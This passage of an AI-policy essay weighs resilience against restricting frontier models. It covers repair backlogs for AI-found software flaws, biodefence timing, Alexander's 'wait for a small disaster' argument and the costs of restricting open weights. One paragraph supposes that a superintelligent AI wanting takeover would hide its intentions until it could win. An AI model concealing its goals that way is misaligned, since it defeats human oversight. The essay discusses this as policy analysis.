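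| Remedy | Limits the damage after it succeeds | Keep false documents on the server to mislead a thief | Investigate openly and, in extreme cases, rerun the vote |

DNA screening is a form of avoidance. Unlike avoidance, defence and remedy can help even if nobody notices the attacker until the attack has begun.

Bernardi and colleagues define "resilience" as the capacity to keep adapting. A resilient society identifies risks, chooses responses, carries them out, measures the results and starts again. They compare restriction to cutting carbon emissions, and adaptation to building flood defences. About 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation, whereas they think policy on the most advanced AI concentrates on the models themselves. They admit that adaptation can be slow, as it was with smoking, where societies took decades to act after the dangers were widely understood.

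Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take a stronger position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They announced a new research organisation in November 2026 and called resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks, one that "must become central". They expect AI to keep improving quickly and very capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that don't depend on aligning models or stopping their spread. They also argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on the models' abilities.

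Slow adoption of AI has mixed effects on resilience. If organisations are slow to adopt AI, its harms may arrive more slowly, but the same organisations will also be slow to install defences. A small criminal group has no procurement department or safety regulator to slow it down, so it may adopt a new model long before the hospital it attacks does.

In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) attributes the neglect to a mismatch between who pays for protection and who benefits. A hospital that buys a backup system pays the whole cost, but its patients, its insurers and neighbouring hospitals share the benefit, so it buys less protection than the whole group would want. Mengesha proposes that companies and governments commit to responses in advance, agree on shared procedures and set up permanent bodies to coordinate them, as they do for nuclear accidents and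 pandemics.

Some parts of society may be getting less resilient. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) argues that American critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard it. A power company that relies on AI for its core operations gives attackers another target.

### A test on software flaws

Resilience is easiest to test in software, because defenders can repair it and several organisations count the repairs. More than 100,000 software flaws had entered the public records for 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

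The number of recorded flaws doubled while the share that attackers exploited held steady, so the number of exploited flaws also doubled, from fewer than 700 to about 1,400. But defenders know about the flaws that are recorded, so part of the increase in recorded flaws is good news. Defenders usually can't tell in advance which one in 70 flaws attackers will exploit, so finding more flaws also creates a lot of repair work that turns out not to matter.

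Anthropic's public ledger of flaws that its models found in open-source software shows that repairs have fallen far behind discoveries. Anyone can read this software's code, and its maintainers are often volunteers. According to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, VulnCheck counted 217 flaws listed as fixed as of November 2 and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, a repair rate of about 4%. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that between September 8 and November 2, Anthropic's total rose by nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes.

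The 4% figure is too low. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's figures with Anthropic's dashboard, which lists 629 repaired flaws out of 5,087 reported to 680 projects, or about 12%. The dashboard includes repairs by maintainers who never replied to Anthropic. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and ends its article with an advertisement for its products.

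Even 12% is low, amounting to about 90 repairs a month over seven months. At that pace, maintainers would need more than four years to repair the other 4,458 flaws, assuming nobody reported new ones.

AI now finds software flaws much faster than people can check them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the flaws in one academic test at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. By October the company had more than 29,000 candidate flaws, but its staff had reviewed only about 6,000. It sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked to receive everything.

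Those maintainers now do the checking. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 covered by his published results, 19 weren't security flaws, six were minor and nine still awaited a decision. In another analysis that Cornelißen cites, Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as critical or high in severity, whereas maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Inflated ratings make it harder for volunteers to decide what to fix first when their time is limited.

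Better checking can improve the results, at least on a small scale. Cornelißen's own project checked every finding before reporting it and supplied evidence that the maintainer could reproduce. Maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it reported in 15 projects.

### What defenders gained by going first

Most of the flaws in the ledger come from Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Two years earlier, Bernardi and colleagues had recommended giving defenders this kind of head start, arguing that the best models stay ahead of widely available ones for a while and that defenders can use that lead.

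The ledger doesn't show everything Glasswing achieved, because partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can repair their own products without telling outsiders how many flaws they removed. Anthropic has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). An internal "issue" may be much less serious than a flaw in widely used software. Still, the gap between 18,000 repairs in one company and 629 across 680 open-source projects suggests that an organisation that has paid staff and controls its own code can make much better use of a head start.

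VulnCheck credits Anthropic with finding 442 of the flaws in the public records, about 0.5% of the year's total, and has seen attackers exploit only two. At the general exploitation rate of 1.4%, the expected number would be about six. VulnCheck takes the low number as a sign that the findings were less dangerous than Anthropic implied. But it could also be a sign that finding the flaws early worked, because a flaw is less likely to be useful to an attacker if defenders find and repair it first. There are too few cases to favour either explanation much.

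The head start was too short for open-source software. Defenders had found thousands of flaws, but on September 8, five months after the launch, the ledger listed only 202 fixes. By September 17, people could download GLM-5.3, which has comparable hacking skills.

The delay is more dangerous when somebody else finds the same flaw. The number of these duplicates in the ledger rose from two to 1,670 in those eight weeks. Anthropic used to give maintainers 90 days before making a flaw public. According to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), it will allow 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others from January 2027. Zorz (2026) explains in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that the deadlines are shorter because AI makes others more likely to find the same flaw, so keeping it secret protects users for less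 time.

A shorter deadline puts useful pressure on a company that has been ignoring a report, but a volunteer who can't finish a repair in 30 days will see the flaw published first. Anthropic has reorganised Glasswing and another programme into three levels of access so that more defenders can use its models. Todd writes in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that experts still regard repair as the bottleneck. Paying maintainers, or giving them tested repairs along with the reports, would probably help more than another 10,000 findings.

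### Biological defences

A finished software repair can reach millions of computers within days, but a vaccine takes much longer because people have to design, test and manufacture it, then give it to each person individually. Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example of a bottleneck that AI doesn't remove by itself. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks. They want researchers to ask how to speed up trials, for instance by replacing some testing with computer simulation.

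Hospitals also have good reasons for caution. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a tool from Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. An AI system for detecting outbreaks could fail the same way.

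Speed matters so much because epidemics grow exponentially. Suppose doctors notice an outbreak at 100 cases, it doubles every five days, and a treatment takes 100 days to arrive. After 20 doublings there would be about 105 million cases. If better air filtration and isolation slowed the doubling to every ten days, there would be about 102,000, roughly a thousandth as many. (Real outbreaks slow down as people change their behaviour or become immune, so the first number is an upper limit.)

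This makes measures that work against any airborne pathogen especially valuable. A filter removes particles without anyone knowing their genetic sequence, so it doesn't need updating for each new pathogen an AI model can design. Bostrom includes better air filtration, outbreak monitoring and public health capacity among the protective work that deserves more support. But building owners have to install the filters before an outbreak, and each pays for protection that mostly benefits other people, which is the problem Mengesha describes.

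Biological defenders therefore probably can't keep up with AI by reacting, as software defenders at least try to do. They depend much more on preparation, and deaths can't be reversed. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that adaptation has trouble with harms that become irreversible before society can respond. For these harms, a few extra months of restriction are more valuable than in software, if someone uses them to prepare.

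### Waiting for a first small disaster

Even if restriction would help, governments may not accept it yet. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that AI safety advocates should mostly wait before pushing for it. He thinks the public strongly resists preparing for a disaster but is eager to react once one happens, as it was after the September 11 attacks and at the start of COVID. He therefore considers pushing early thankless and a drain on political influence, and would do it only where waiting for the first small disaster would be too late.

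Alexander applies this test to three threats, including AI takeover and criminal hacking with open-weight models. A superintelligent AI that wanted to take over would hide its intentions until it could win, so there might be no smaller disaster first, and research to prevent a takeover could take years. That threat justifies acting early. Criminal hacking with open-weight models doesn't, because the criminals would cause billions of dollars of damage and provoke a ban long before they could bring down the internet.

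Bioterrorism is the difficult case. Alexander notes that the median attack by a non-state group in Wikipedia's list killed nobody, and that classic agents such as anthrax and ricin don't spread from person to person on a large scale. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. An anthrax campaign that would have killed one person will kill two, and he expects the government to panic and ban everything in response.

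The best counterargument, which he raises himself, is that bioterrorism is so rare and AI is improving so fast that nobody may attempt an attack between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. He replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, and that hacking alone should get people's attention.

An example with made-up numbers shows how much depends on that answer. Suppose effectiveness doubles every three months. Going from twice as effective to a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings, or 2.25 years. If AI-assisted attempts happen at random at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of none in t years is e^(−λt). With an average of one attempt every five years, there is a 64% chance of no attempts, and so no warning, during those 2.25 years. With an average of one a year, the chance falls to 11%.

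Those figures assume that investigators recognise AI's part in every attempt, which is unlikely if attackers use downloaded models. If investigators recognise it in half of the attempts, the chance of no warning rises from 11% to 32%, even with one attempt a year.

A ban after the disaster would also leave people with the copies they had already downloaded. If the government took six months to act, and models kept doubling in usefulness to attackers every three months, developers could publish a model four times as useful as the one used in the first attack.

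Hacking hasn't yet had the effect Alexander predicts. The rise in attacks in autumn 2026 led to official warnings in Britain and the United States, but by early December it hadn't led to an American ban on open-weight models. Perhaps the damage was still too small. Either way, the response so far only weakly supports the idea that hacking will prompt restrictions in time to prevent a biological attack.

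Bostrom agrees that spectacular warnings create political will, but he draws nearly the opposite lesson, because international agreements and surveillance systems take years to build and a dangerous discovery might leave only days to respond. Alexander is more convincing about politics, since a campaign for early restriction could easily fail and make the next one harder. He also accepts policies that happen to limit open-weight models if they are good for other reasons. For biology, these could include strict testing before release and preparations that governments can switch on after a first attack, which would shorten the most dangerous delay in his plan.

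### What restriction costs

If the most capable models stay on the servers of a few companies, those companies decide who may use them, for what and at what price. Governments can pressure a few companies much more easily than millions of people with their own copies. The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to shut off two models worldwide shows how quickly such pressure can take effect. Alexander describes the choice as "free yeomen vs. corporate serfs", though he thinks there are other, harder ways to stay free without open weights.

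Bernardi and colleagues count wider distribution of decision-making power among the benefits of open release, along with more competition and outside scrutiny. A government or company with sole access to the best tools for hacking and persuasion could use them against everyone else. Restricting access to models while also conducting mass surveillance would increase this danger, because the same few institutions could hold the strongest models and watch anyone who might object.

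Restriction can also leave the public with less warning, because outsiders learn less about a model when its developer keeps the weights private. Bostrom mentions a similar argument about nuclear secrets. In the late 1970s the American magazine *The Progressive* published an article by Howard Morland with details of the hydrogen bomb, despite a legal challenge from the government. Morland argued that secrecy protected the nuclear establishment from criticism.

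If Alexander is right that people act only after small disasters, effective restriction creates a further problem by preventing many of them. If somebody later steals or publishes a much stronger model, the public may first face the danger in a large disaster, with defences that nobody has practised using.

But a developer can restrict a model without keeping its abilities secret. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview publicly on the day it limited access, and governments or independent evaluators can test a model that nobody else may download. This openness preserves some of the warning that secrecy would remove, but it does much less to reduce the concentration of power, since people who know what a model can do still need permission to use it.

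A narrower restriction would leave more power with the public. Anthropic has said it supports open-weight models "that don't have dangerous capabilities", but Alexander points out that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking skills within a year. Hacking uses much of the same knowledge as ordinary programming, so a rule against models with hacking skills could cover almost every strong model. Dangerous biology is easier to separate from other knowledge, and a model trained without it could still write software, translate and teach.
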